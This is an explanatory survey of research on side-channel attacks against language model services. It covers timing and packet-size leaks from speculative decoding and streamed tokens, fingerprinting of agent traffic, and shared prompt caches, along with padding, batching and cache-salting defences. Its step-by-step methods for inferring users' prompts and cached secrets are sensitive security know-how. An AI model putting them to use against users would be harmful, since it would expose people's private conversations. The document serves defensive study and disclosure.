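Recovering personal data requires much stronger assumptions. The attacker, who sees only the timing of the replies, must be able to add text to the victim's prompt and make the victim's software send it repeatedly with the same secret each time. Carlini and Nasr give the example of a dishonest company that builds a research tool on another company's model and writes the prompt template around the user's private input.

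Such an attacker adds a yes-or-no question about the secret that the main model can answer but the predictor can't. If the predictor always proposes "no", the main model rejects the proposal only when the answer is "yes". A rejection forces the server to redo the tokens that follow, so the second token arrives late. The attacker can then ask about the next digit.

In tests on open models, the best question revealed the first digit 97.2% of the time with a main model of 7 billion parameters and 99.3% of the time with one of 70 billion. Carlini and Nasr mention phone and credit card numbers as possible targets, but the secret in these tests was a number between 1 and 1,000. They acknowledge that the method sometimes gets a digit wrong, and an error is more likely in a long number.

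### Patterns of accepted tokens

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) targeted a medical chatbot with a known list of 50 questions, recording how many tokens each round produced instead of how long it took. The attacker asked each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the sequences of token counts, then tried to identify which question a victim had asked.

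They tested four schemes that get their proposals from different sources. REST looks up continuations in a store of existing text, LADE reuses phrases from the model's own earlier output, BiLD uses a small separate model, and EAGLE predicts from the main model's internal features. Results depended on the temperature, a setting whose higher values make the model's choice of tokens more random.

| Scheme | Correct at temperature 0.3 | Correct at temperature 1.0 |
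|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% |
| Guessing | 2% | 2% |

At a low temperature, the same question produces nearly the same reply and sequence. More randomness varies the wording, which makes the sequence a less reliable fingerprint. REST was less affected because its proposals were right more often and followed more stable patterns.

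The attack is much weaker if the attacker does not know the exact questions. When Wei and colleagues rephrased the questions, accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for LADE and BiLD. In another test, an attacker who trained only on a list of 50 common diseases guessed a disease that shared symptoms with the correct one in 23–36% of cases, compared with 6% for random choices from the list. A chatbot that accepts free-form questions is therefore harder to attack than one with a fixed menu of questions.

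REST also exposes the text it looks up. Proposed tokens can only come from the store, so when several tokens arrive together, a user who knows how the scheme works can infer that the store contains that sequence. Wei and colleagues used ordinary requests for text to extract about 200,000 distinct sequences in three hours from a store of 120,000 conversations. The attacker is a customer reading their own replies, so encryption doesn't prevent the attack. If the store contained other customers' conversations, the speed-up would disclose their text.

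### Timing compared with packet sizes

Wei and colleagues also compared the two signals. They ran EAGLE on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles from the client, using vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. At temperature 0.3, they could identify the right question 77.6% of the time from packet sizes, but only 14.4% of the time from the gaps between packets. Under simulated heavy load, accuracy from timing fell to 6.4%. This suggests that timing alone is a poor way to identify one question among many. The near-perfect scores of Carlini and Nasr are consistent with this result, because they had to distinguish two very different prompts instead of 50 medical questions.

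The packet-size attack still made minor use of timing, to group packets that arrived within 55 milliseconds of each other. Gu and colleagues therefore class the speculation leak as traffic analysis in which timing may play a part.

| What the attacker learns | What the attacker must observe |
|---|---|
| Language of a translation | Total time, plus the sizes of the request and the reply |
| Class behind an explanation | Total time and the size of the request |
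| One of two prompts, open systems and GPT-3.5 | Gaps between packets |
| One of two prompts, Claude 3 Opus | Gaps between packets and packet sizes |
| Topic or language on the ChatGPT website | Gaps between packets and packet sizes |
| A secret number in the prompt | Delay of the second token, with control over part of the prompt |
| One of 50 medical questions | Packet sizes, as a stand-in for tokens per round |
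| Text in the predictor's store | Tokens per round in the attacker's own replies |

### Later tests

The GPT-4 and Claude 3 measurements apply to servers as they were in 2024. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) developed an attack that infers the size of each token and whether an optimization such as speculative decoding produced it. In medical and financial applications, the attack predicted private attributes with 71–92% accuracy on vLLM and 50–90% on ChatGPT.

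*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and judged only one to be fully defended against traffic analysis. It also noted that DeepSeek had begun to use multi-token prediction, in which the model itself proposes several tokens, and that this could create a similar leak.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models that they hosted themselves. They found that the model mainly determines how a reply streams, while the type of prompt determines how long generation lasts. Using packet sizes, bursts and timing, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% balanced accuracy and the type of prompt, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy. Encrypted traffic can reveal topics even without speculative decoding, because classifiers can learn from the whole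 sequence of packet sizes and gaps.

*Speedbumps* (2026) studies how attackers can also use speculative decoding to reduce a service's availability, by sending inputs that make the decoding less efficient and so slow the service down.

### Hiding the pattern of speculation

Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at a fixed interval. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message, and if several are ready, the extra ones wait. An interval of 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases traffic by 50–300%. At 80 milliseconds, the extra traffic falls below 10%, and each token arrives 4–13 milliseconds later. Fixed intervals remove the variation in speed but do not hide the length of the reply, which an observer can estimate even more easily when every token takes the same time.

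Wei and colleagues tested three ways of disguising the number of tokens per round. Making all tokens the same size is not enough, because a packet with five tokens is still larger than a packet with two. At a temperature of 0.8, the results for their first set of questions were:

| Defence | LADE | BiLD | REST | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 65% | 49.2% | 100% | – |
| Combine the tokens of 20 rounds | 9.2% | 11.2% | 52% | Longer waits between pieces of text |
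| Add up to 48 random bytes | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5–8 times as many text bytes |
| Pad every packet to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as many text bytes |

Combining 20 of the 60-millisecond rounds in the example above would make new text appear only every 1.2 seconds. The 230-fold figure for full padding overstates the growth in total traffic because it leaves out the wrapper around the text. With a 150-byte wrapper on each packet, traffic would grow about eightfold. Wei and colleagues also suggest spreading each round's tokens over several packets and holding back any excess for later rounds, but they did not test this.

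None of these measures protects the text in the predictor's store from a customer who can see which tokens arrive together. For that leak, Wei and colleagues recommend filling the store only with public data and anonymizing any personal information in it.

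## Inferring topics from encrypted reply traffic

A network observer can learn what a reply is about even if the server's speed never varies, because encryption adds only a constant amount to each message's size.

Cloudflare hosts models and relays traffic to them. Its post *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes a streamed answer about Portugal in which the packet carrying the token "Port" was 95 bytes long and the next, carrying "ug", was 93. Subtracting a constant 91 bytes gives token lengths of four and two letters. An observer who does this for every packet learns the length of each token in order, but not the tokens themselves.

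Some services sent the whole reply so far with each new token. An observer could then subtract the size of each message from the size of the next to get the same list of token lengths.

### Reconstructing replies from token lengths

Many sentences share the same sequence of token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, count at least 880 English nouns with four letters and 905 with five, so a sentence missing one noun of each length has nearly 800,000 possible completions. Chatbot replies are much more predictable than this suggests, because they reuse the same opening phrases, warnings and list formats. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models on GPT-4's replies from a public collection of conversations to translate sequences of token lengths into English.

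The attack first divides the reply into segments using tokens of length one, which are almost certainly punctuation marks, since even the word "a" normally includes a leading space. One model then reconstructs the first segment from its token lengths alone. A second model reconstructs each later segment from its token lengths and the recovered text of the previous segment. Each model produces several candidates, and the attack keeps the one with the highest probability under that model.

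Weiss and colleagues scored the results by using another language model to compare the meaning of the original and the reconstruction. They counted any similarity above 0.5 as a success, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Part of the reply | Similarity above 0.5 | Similarity above 0.9 | Every character correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| First two segments | 37.9% | 13.6% | 0.9% |
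| Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The paper's headline figures, 29% of replies reconstructed and the topic inferred for 55%, cover only the first segment of each reply. That segment is often the most revealing, because chatbots tend to restate the question there. But the similarity threshold for success, 0.5, is lenient. For example, the attack rendered a sentence about alcohol's effect on liver function as one about its effect on sleep patterns, which counted as a success with a similarity of 0.66. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol, but not which health problem they asked about.

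On traffic captured from real services, the success rate for first segments ranged from 17.7% for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs, to 53% for custom chatbots in OpenAI's marketplace. The models had learned only from GPT-4's replies but still succeeded 30–41% of the time on Microsoft's Copilot. When Weiss and colleagues trained the first model on ordinary web text instead, its success rate on GPT-4 was only 5%, so the attack depends heavily on training on chatbot replies.

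Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied widely on other replies and models. It also noted that the attacker has no original to compare with, so a fluent reconstruction may be nearly perfect or almost entirely wrong. The attacker can use the model's own confidence as a rough guide, but it doesn't prove that a reconstruction is correct.

### Recognizing a topic without recovering the words

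An observer does not need to reconstruct conversations to find those about a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or represented each reply as a list of encrypted message sizes and a list of the time gaps between messages. Replies to similar questions tend to have similar openings, formats and lengths, so they produce similar lists. A classifier trained on enough labelled examples can learn these patterns without knowing which word produced which number.

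The target topic was the legality of money laundering. The 100 phrasings ranged from a plain question about whether it is a crime to questions about penalties and international law. McDonald and Bar Or held out 20 phrasings to test the classifier on wordings absent from its training data. The 11,716 background questions came from Quora and covered subjects such as rainbows, job interviews and plant cells. The researchers added random spaces to the prompts to avoid cached results and set the temperature to 1.0 to make the replies vary.

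They compared three kinds of classifier:

- LightGBM builds a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A tree might ask whether the seventh message is larger than a certain size.
- The LSTM, a neural network for sequences, reads the messages in order and learns which parts of the reply to give the most weight.
- The third classifier adapts BERT, a language model that had already learned from ordinary text. It sorts sizes and gaps into 50 ranges each and treats each range as a word.

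The best AUPRC for each of the 28 models ranged from 71.2% for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100%, after rounding, for Mistral Large. The paper's text reports 17 models above 98%, but its detailed results show only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%.

The choice of classifier sometimes made a large difference. For Llama 4 Scout, BERT reached 97.6% and the LSTM only 70.0%, so one classifier's failure is weak evidence that a service is safe. In a larger collection of 121,111 conversations with GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure cloud, all three classifiers improved with more training data. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had no statistically significant effect, although it had greatly weakened most of the attacks based on patterns of accepted tokens.

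The experiment tested a narrow topic. Most of the target prompts are versions of nearly the same question, and few of the background questions are likely to resemble them. It might be much harder to separate money laundering from tax evasion, or to recognize a broad subject such as political dissent, where replies can vary widely.

### Packet sizes compared with timing

McDonald and Bar Or also trained each classifier on packet sizes alone and on timing alone. For the LSTM, they report an average AUPRC of 97.1% with sizes and 71.8% with timing. The 97.1% is close to the median of the 28 size-only results, but their arithmetic mean is about 89%, compared with about 71% for timing. By either measure, most of the leak comes from packet sizes, and timing alone does only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing.

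The balance changes when a service sends several tokens at once, as these LSTM results show:

| Model | Tokens per message | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.0 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 1.0 | 98.3% | 75.4% | 98.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7 | 76.3% | 82.4% | 83.1% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 2.2 | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

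For Mistral Large, timing added no information beyond the sizes. For Claude 3 Haiku, the two signals were equally informative and complemented each other, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, timing was more informative. A provider that disguises only the sizes may therefore leave a useful timing signal. But batching does not explain all the differences. Amazon's Nova Pro sent about one token at a time, yet its best score was only 77.5%.

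### The limits of "100% precision"

*Whisper Leak* projects a precision of 100% for 17 models at 10,000 background conversations per target, because the classifiers raised no false alarms in a limited test. The published results suggest how small that test was. At 50% recall, eight models have a projected precision of 100% and the next best have 10.5%, with nothing in between. A single false alarm among 2,343 background conversations would cause exactly this drop:

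0.5 / (0.5 + 10,000 / 2,343) ≈ 10.5%

The number 2,343 is a fifth of 11,716, the same share as the target phrasings kept for testing. A precision of 100% therefore appears to mean that there were no false alarms among about 2,340 conversations.

When an event does not occur in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. Here that is 3 / 2,343, or 0.13%. At 20% recall, the true precision could then be as low as

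0.2 / (0.2 + 10,000 × 0.0013) ≈ 1.5%

It could also be close to 100%, since the test was too small to distinguish the two. The eight models with no false alarms even at 50% recall are more worrying, because a threshold that flags fewer targets should also produce fewer false alarms. But a test would need about 150,000 background conversations with no false alarms to establish with the same confidence that at least half the alarms are genuine at 20% recall.

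McDonald and Bar Or argue that a real attacker could do better by collecting more training data or watching several conversations with the same user. Repeated observation would help considerably if the errors were independent, but a user who often asks about banking law might trigger the same false alarm every time.

### Identifying models and kinds of request

Most of these attacks used different data and assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. The benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, published in September 2026, applies the same method to several targets. Its 60,000 interactions come from sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten models. The prompts are divided evenly among summarization, coding, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests.

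The accuracies mentioned earlier, 97.7% for identifying the model and 76.7% for identifying the prompt category, come from the paper's summary, but its detailed results give 95.7% and 67.4%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time for the model and 16.7% for the category. The 67.4% figure comes from a strict test in which the classifier saw only the reply traffic and had to categorize prompts absent from its training data. Request traffic alone also identified the category 51.7% of the time. The median encrypted request for a summary was 1,388 bytes, while the medians for the other categories were between 78 and 283 bytes.

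Timing was the strongest single group of features for recognizing the prompt category, with 55.4% accuracy by itself compared with 49.1% for packet size. Removing packet size from the full set lowered accuracy by 8.3 points, slightly more than the 7.3 points lost by removing timing, so each group carried information that the other lacked. Coding and mathematics were the easiest categories to confuse because their replies arrived at similar intervals.

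These results are compatible with *Whisper Leak*, where sizes revealed more than timing. Replies to a narrow question tend to repeat phrases, which leave a pattern of sizes, whereas replies within a broad category such as coding or summarization share few phrases. The test conditions probably also favoured timing. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server and captured the traffic at the client's network interface, so the measurements included little of the delay that other customers and a long internet route would add.

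The classifier also had a closed set of labels. Every reply came from a known model and every prompt from one of the six categories, whereas a real observer would encounter many that fit none of them. Increasing the number of candidate models to 20 reduced accuracy only to 92.2%, but rewording the prompts reduced it from 93.2% to 69.5%.

### Traffic from AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task. It may call the model many times and use tools such as web search between calls, which adds a pattern of pauses and bursts to the traffic. Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents working on ten kinds of task, including bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. In their paper's summary, they report 2,838 runs and an accuracy of up to 90.7% in identifying the task, but in the detailed results they report 3,970 usable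 runs and an accuracy of about 86%.

Without size information, the classifier still identified the task 54–59% of the time from the timing of the traffic, compared with 10% for guessing. Padding alone would therefore not conceal what the agents were doing. The classifier reached 66.5% accuracy from a single agent's traffic in teams whose members communicated directly, and 78% in teams with a central planner. But accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when a classifier trained on one kind of team was tested on the other.

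Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, studied traffic between users and individual agents. Their system, AgentPrint, recognized five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy. It also identified which of 50 agents a user was using with an F1-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.866. When the test included agents it had not seen in training, the median F1-score was above 0.80.

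A user's choice of agents can reveal something about them, since a software engineer and a doctor rely on different ones. AgentPrint used simulated users' activity over time to rank 12 groups of occupations, and the right group was among its top three 73.9% of the time. Guessing would achieve 25% if all groups were equally common. These simulated users had jobs in which language models are especially useful, and accuracy fell to 58.9% when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in the database. Accuracy was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred to use, but this was a small sample of people who already had experience with agents.

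### Recovering whole conversations

*NetEcho*, by Zhang and colleagues, combines topic recognition with reconstruction. The attacker uses the same application as the victim and stores thousands of conversations along with their traffic. When the victim's traffic arrives, the attacker looks up stored conversations with similar traffic and has a language model write a reply that fits both those examples and the observed token lengths. A second model then guesses the prompt. The attacker submits that guess to the application, checks whether it produces similar traffic, and refines it over three rounds.

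On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of 95% of conversations by the paper's standard of at least 50% similarity. For the medical data, this standard is a poor measure of the attack's success, because the prompts were highly structured questionnaires and those the attacker only looked up already had a semantic similarity of 0.94 to the victim's. After the full attack, the score was between 0.94 and 0.96.

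The legal replies are better evidence, because their character-by-character similarity to the original rose from 0.42 for the retrieved examples to between 0.49 and 0.94, depending on the service. The attacker knew which application the victim used and had collected examples from the same field, so the experiment does not show that an observer could reconstruct an arbitrary conversation.

### Padding, batching and extra packets

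McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The simplest is random padding, in which the server attaches a string of random length to each message and the user's software ignores it. With batching, the server waits until it has several tokens and sends them together. The third defence injects fake packets at random intervals so that the observer can't tell which packets carry text.

GPT-4o mini was the hardest case, because it was highly vulnerable and benefited unusually little from the defences:

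| Defence | AUPRC before | AUPRC after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger steps |
| Injected packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

The padding result comes from live traffic on Microsoft's service, while the other two come from simulations on traffic recorded from OpenAI. The reductions are between 3.5 and 4.8 points, but this can matter greatly when the target is rare. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini's score was only 5.2 points lower on Microsoft's service than on OpenAI's, but the projected precision at 50% recall was 0.4% instead of 100%. An attack that still works well on a balanced test set may therefore be useless for mass surveillance, although it could help an observer who already suspects a particular person.

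Random padding hides individual tokens better than it hides the reply as a whole. Suppose each message gets between 0 and 36 extra characters, with every number equally likely. The standard deviation of this noise is about 10.7 characters, more than the length of most tokens. But over a reply of 200 tokens, an observer who knows the average padding can estimate the average token length to within about 10.7 / √200, or 0.8 characters. Padding also doesn't change the number of packets or the gaps between them.

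How much padding helps depends on what else leaks. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, padding reduced topic recognition to what an attacker could achieve from the number of tokens per burst alone. For GPT-4o, accuracy on ten medical topics was then about 11%, barely better than guessing, compared with 73% when the attacker could also use token lengths. For DeepSeek's chatbot, accuracy with padding was still 73%, because the bursts from multi-token prediction remained visible.

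In *Whisper Leak*'s simulations, sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models. Services that already batched tokens were not reliably safe, however. The attack still scored 99% against Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time. Providers had probably chosen these batch sizes to reduce network overhead or screen updates, not to protect privacy.

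Injecting packets also had uneven effects. It reduced the AUPRC of a size-based attack from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini but made no difference for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *NetEcho*'s simulations, adding 20% more packets had little effect in most cases, while doubling the number cut topic recognition to between 12% and 39%. The fake packets in those simulations were copies of real ones, so the two experiments are not directly comparable.

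Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate removes both signals within a reply but has the same drawbacks as the fixed intervals that Carlini and Nasr proposed against speculative decoding. McDonald and Bar Or prefer injecting packets because this does not delay the text. Turning streaming off hides the sequence of tokens completely, but leaves the reply's total size and duration visible and makes the user wait for the full text.

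### What providers changed

Cloudflare introduced random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported the token-length attack. It adds a random string to each streamed message in a field called "p", which existing applications can ignore. The company applied the same protection to AI Gateway, which relays requests to other providers' models.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers of *Whisper Leak* in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. All their main measurements predate the resulting fixes:

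| Provider | Date of fix | Change described |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 | Random text in a field called "obfuscation" |
| xAI | August 2025 | Not specified |
| Mistral | September 2025 | Random text in a field called "p" |
| Microsoft Azure | October 2025 | Random text, following OpenAI's design |

McDonald and Bar Or verified Azure's fix directly and judged that the remaining risk was no longer practical. Both worked for Microsoft, and their test of random padding still gave an AUPRC of 92.9%, so their judgement about current attacks is not a guarantee. Several other providers declined to make changes, and some did not respond. In November 2025, iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack outside research.

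A provider's fix may not protect people who use applications built on its model. For example, a medical chatbot may run on its own server and call a model through a padded API. Padding protects the connection between the provider and the chatbot's server, but the server removes the padding and may stream the reply to the patient one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues found this weakness in common software for building chatbots. In their tests, a chatbot based on GPT-4o revealed the medical topic 92% of the time, compared with 73% for OpenAI's own API, which grouped tokens.

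The same survey, from October 2025, found that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini chatbots combined batching with padding. Cloudflare was the only API provider it identified as having announced padding. OpenAI had already added its obfuscation field by then, so the survey's measurements of OpenAI's API may predate that change. Developers who build on any of these APIs have to pad or batch the last connection to the user separately.

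## Shared prompt caches: how they reveal other users' text, and how to prevent it

If a service reuses one customer's KV cache for another customer's request, either customer can learn about the other's prompts from the replies to their own requests, without seeing the other's traffic.

### How a server finds a matching prefix

A token's keys and values depend on every token before it, so a server can reuse them only if the new prompt matches the old one from the very first token. To find matches quickly, vLLM and similar programs divide each prompt into blocks of B tokens and compute a hash for each block. A hash is a short fingerprint that in practice never coincides for different inputs. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, gives the rule as

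h₀ = H(first B tokens)

hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, next B tokens)

Each hash includes the previous one, so hⱼ identifies the whole prompt up to the end of its block. If blocks hold 16 tokens and two 48-token prompts differ only in the 20th token, the prompts share the first block but not the second or third, even though the third contains the same text in both. SGLang, another widely used serving program, stores prefixes in a tree instead and can match them to the exact token.

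When a request arrives, the server looks up the hashes of its blocks in order until one is missing. It reuses the keys and values of the matching blocks and runs prefill only on the rest, so the first token arrives sooner. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens, Addagada measured a time to first token of 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 milliseconds with it. The hash covers the text but not the customer's identity, so anyone who sends the same prefix gets the faster reply.

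The timing gap between cache hits and misses is not always clear. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that it grows with prefix length and model size, and shrinks on faster hardware. On a busy server, queueing time can hide it completely.

### Testing guesses one at a time

Suppose a clinic's application sends a form to the model for each patient. The form has 500 tokens of fixed text, then a diagnosis, then 1,500 tokens of standard instructions. An attacker who knows the form but not the diagnosis submits it with four different guesses and gets these (invented) times:

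| Diagnosis in the attacker's request | TTFT |
|---|---|
| Asthma | 128 ms |
| Diabetes | 133 ms |
| Epilepsy | 42 ms |
| Gout | 126 ms |

All four requests reuse the fixed opening. Only the epilepsy version also matches the diagnosis and the instructions after it, so the server can skip almost all of its prefill. The attacker concludes that someone recently submitted a form with this diagnosis, but doesn't learn who.

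The attacker can then keep the correct value and guess the next field. Ten fields with four possible values each take at most 40 guesses this way, compared with more than a million to try every combination.

The attacker's own requests also enter the cache. A second test of "asthma" would be fast because of the first, so the attacker can't simply repeat a guess and average the times. If all four guesses are slow, the right diagnosis may be missing from the list, the server may have deleted the victim's entry, or the requests may have gone to a different machine.

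### Early Bird, PromptPeek and InputSnatch

Three attacks showed that this works on real serving software. Early Bird (2024) guesses a prompt token by token from the time to first token (TTFT). According to Addagada, it recovered 100% of tokens on vLLM and SGLang when the cache matched single tokens. Version 0.26.0 of vLLM no longer allows such small blocks. With the default block size of 16 tokens, an attacker who knows nothing about the next block must guess all 16 at once, out of about 10⁸³ possibilities. This protects free text, but a form is still vulnerable because the attacker may already know most of its text. If the only unknown in a block is an eight-digit account number, there are at most 10⁸ possibilities, whatever the block size.

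PromptPeek (2025) reached 99–100% on SGLang. Addagada describes it as comparing TTFT patterns across a list of known prompts, but Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on PromptPeek, describe it in *CACHEPRUNE* as reading scheduling priority. SGLang can serve the request with the longest cached prefix first, so if an attacker submits several guesses together, the correct one tends to come back before the others.

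InputSnatch (2024) fills in the unknown fields of a known template. Under realistic limits on time and request rate, it extracted 62% of diseases but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions, presumably because a disease is a short name from a limited list.

These rates are not directly comparable, because the attackers started with different knowledge and had different goals. Yan and Zhang reran Early Bird and InputSnatch on their own SGLang server, along with OptiLeak (2026), which uses the order of replies. The server handled one request at a time and matched single tokens, both of which help the attacker. Early Bird had to find one token among 467 candidates, InputSnatch a name and a medical condition from lists of 500 each, and OptiLeak a sensitive token among a language model's 10,000 most likely guesses.

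| Model | Early Bird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 6.2% | 0% | 67.6% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 33.4% | 34.2% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek distilled model, 14 billion | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% |

The two attacks that rely on time to first token (TTFT) work much better on larger models, because each cached token saves more time. The order of replies reveals information even on the smallest model.

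### An audit of commercial services

For *Timing Attacks on Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to find out whether they cached prompts and who shared the cache. A "victim" account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent a prompt with the same first 4,750 tokens and a different ending, and the researchers timed the reply's first token. They repeated this 250 times and compared the results with 250 timings of entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

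"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" reports detecting caching at eight providers. At seven of them, including OpenAI and Microsoft Azure, customers in different organizations shared a cache for at least one model. For OpenAI and Azure, this was an embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers for search. The caches for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku were shared only within an organization.

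On the services with shared caches, the average precision for recognizing cached prompts from client-measured response times was between 0.71 and 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. An attacker would therefore often be wrong about a single request on most services. Replicate, however, reported its own processing time with each reply, which separated cached from uncached prompts almost perfectly.

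A negative result in the audit is weaker evidence than a positive one. For example, the audit found no caching at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek had already announced the feature. The tests also revealed that OpenAI's embedding model is "decoder-only", which OpenAI had not disclosed. The model shared cached work between prompts with different endings, which is possible only if the processing of each token does not depend on the tokens after it.

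Gu and colleagues informed the affected providers in October 2024 and waited 60 days before publishing. Several made changes in that time, such as ending cache sharing between organizations. By August 2026, according to the companies' documentation, OpenAI limited each cache to one organization, and Anthropic limited each cache to one workspace, a subdivision of an organization, for customers using its own API. Pennas and colleagues note that vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default.

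### Customers behind one provider account

A provider can keep customers' caches separate only if it can tell the customers apart. Many applications reach models through a relay, also called a gateway, which forwards its own customers' requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. If the relay uses the same provider credential for everyone, the provider treats them as a single customer and they all share a cache. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in relays that anyone can install and in commercial services such as OpenRouter, which reports handling more than 200 trillion tokens a month.

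Sun and colleagues could detect cache hits without measuring time. Providers charge less for cached input and therefore report how many input tokens came from the cache. If a relay passes this number on, the customer can see whether a prompt was cached. Delaying replies to hide cache hits would not stop this attack. When Sun and colleagues tried to separate 151 hits from 229 misses by total response time alone, they did barely better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.518, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They lacked suitable measurements of time to first token (TTFT), so a timing attack on the same relays may still be possible.

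Their basic test uses two accounts and four requests. The counts below are those for OpenAI models:

| Request | Sender | Prompt | Cached tokens reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | New random text | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | The same text | 1,408 |
| 3 | Alice | The same text | 1,408 |
| 4 | Bob | Different random text | 0 |

The second request reveals the leak. The third confirms that the cache works, which matters when Bob's count is zero, and the fourth rules out a service that reports cached tokens for everything.

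Sun and colleagues ran the test on five open-source gateways: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. By default, none tied a customer to a particular provider credential. When two customers shared a credential, all five gateways leaked with both OpenAI and Anthropic models, although Anthropic caches a prompt only if the request enables caching. Buying more credentials doesn't help by itself. Three of the gateways select a credential anew for each request, so one customer's prompts gradually spread to every credential's cache.

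Over one week in the summer of 2026, 28 proprietary chat models appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50. Twelve of them, which carried 33.7% of the listed token volume, allowed one account to read cache entries from another. One model showed no leak on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and four were not tested. The 33.7% measures the models' popularity, not the share of requests at risk, because a model may have several routes and was counted if any one of them leaked.

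The leak might instead have come from a provider that shared one cache among all its customers. To check this on one route, Sun and colleagues had each account supply its own provider key. Bob could read Alice's entry in all five trials with OpenRouter's shared credentials and in none of the five with separate keys. The researchers also chained two relays and found that the second could undo the separation the first provided by replacing the customer's identity with its own.

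### Confirming a known prompt and recovering an unknown one

An attacker who already has a text can check with a single request whether someone has used it. This could confirm that a leaked system prompt is genuine, or that someone has asked a model about a particular document or account number. The attacker can't tell which of the cache's users sent the text, so the check reveals more when fewer people share the cache. The text must be long enough for the service to cache it, often at least 1,024 tokens. Coding agents' prompts easily meet this minimum because they put long public instructions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues found that 17 published agent prompts each began with between 1,559 and 8,794 predictable tokens.

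Recovering text that the attacker doesn't have is much harder. Sun and colleagues did this once through a production relay, using a Grok model and a secret they had planted themselves. The secret was eight words long, and each word was one of four known options, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences (16 bits). For the first word, the relay reported 1,127 cached tokens for the right guess and 1,126 for each of the three wrong ones. Their own guesses also created cache entries, so they compared each count with the count for a similar prompt that the victim had never sent.

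They identified all eight words correctly. When they repeated the procedure without the victim's request, the differences disappeared, so the signal must have come from the victim's entry. The whole experiment took about 54 seconds and 258 requests, half of them for this repetition.

An attack on longer or less predictable text would depend on several conditions:

- The service has to report cached tokens precisely. Of 11 Grok models on one relay, only one raised its count by exactly one token at each of three consecutive positions. Two reported in blocks of 128.
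- The attacker must be able to distinguish the victim's cache entry from their own.
- The requests must keep reaching the same cache while the victim's entry is still there. In two further runs with eight candidates, the right word stood out at all seven positions tested, but one wrong guess in each run failed to reach the cached prefix. The researchers treated both runs as failures.
- The right word has to be among the candidates. In local simulations on real conversations, knowing a single starting token raised the share of short passages recovered from 18.9% to 64.5%.
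- The attacker must be able to afford the requests. With 2,048 candidates for each of eight words, the same procedure would take 98,370 requests, though an attacker who accepted more errors could manage with fewer.

Sun and colleagues found no production service where these conditions held reliably enough to recover arbitrary text. For now, confirming known prompts is the more realistic threat.

### Separate caches

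The strongest defence is to give every customer a separate cache. In vLLM, an operator can do this with a salt, an extra value that enters the first hash:

h₀ = H(salt, first B tokens)

Every later hash depends on h₀, so the hashes of two customers with different salts never match, even if they send identical prompts. The vLLM developers added this option after the timing leak received an official vulnerability number in 2025. Salting leaves the stored data as vulnerable to bit flips as before.

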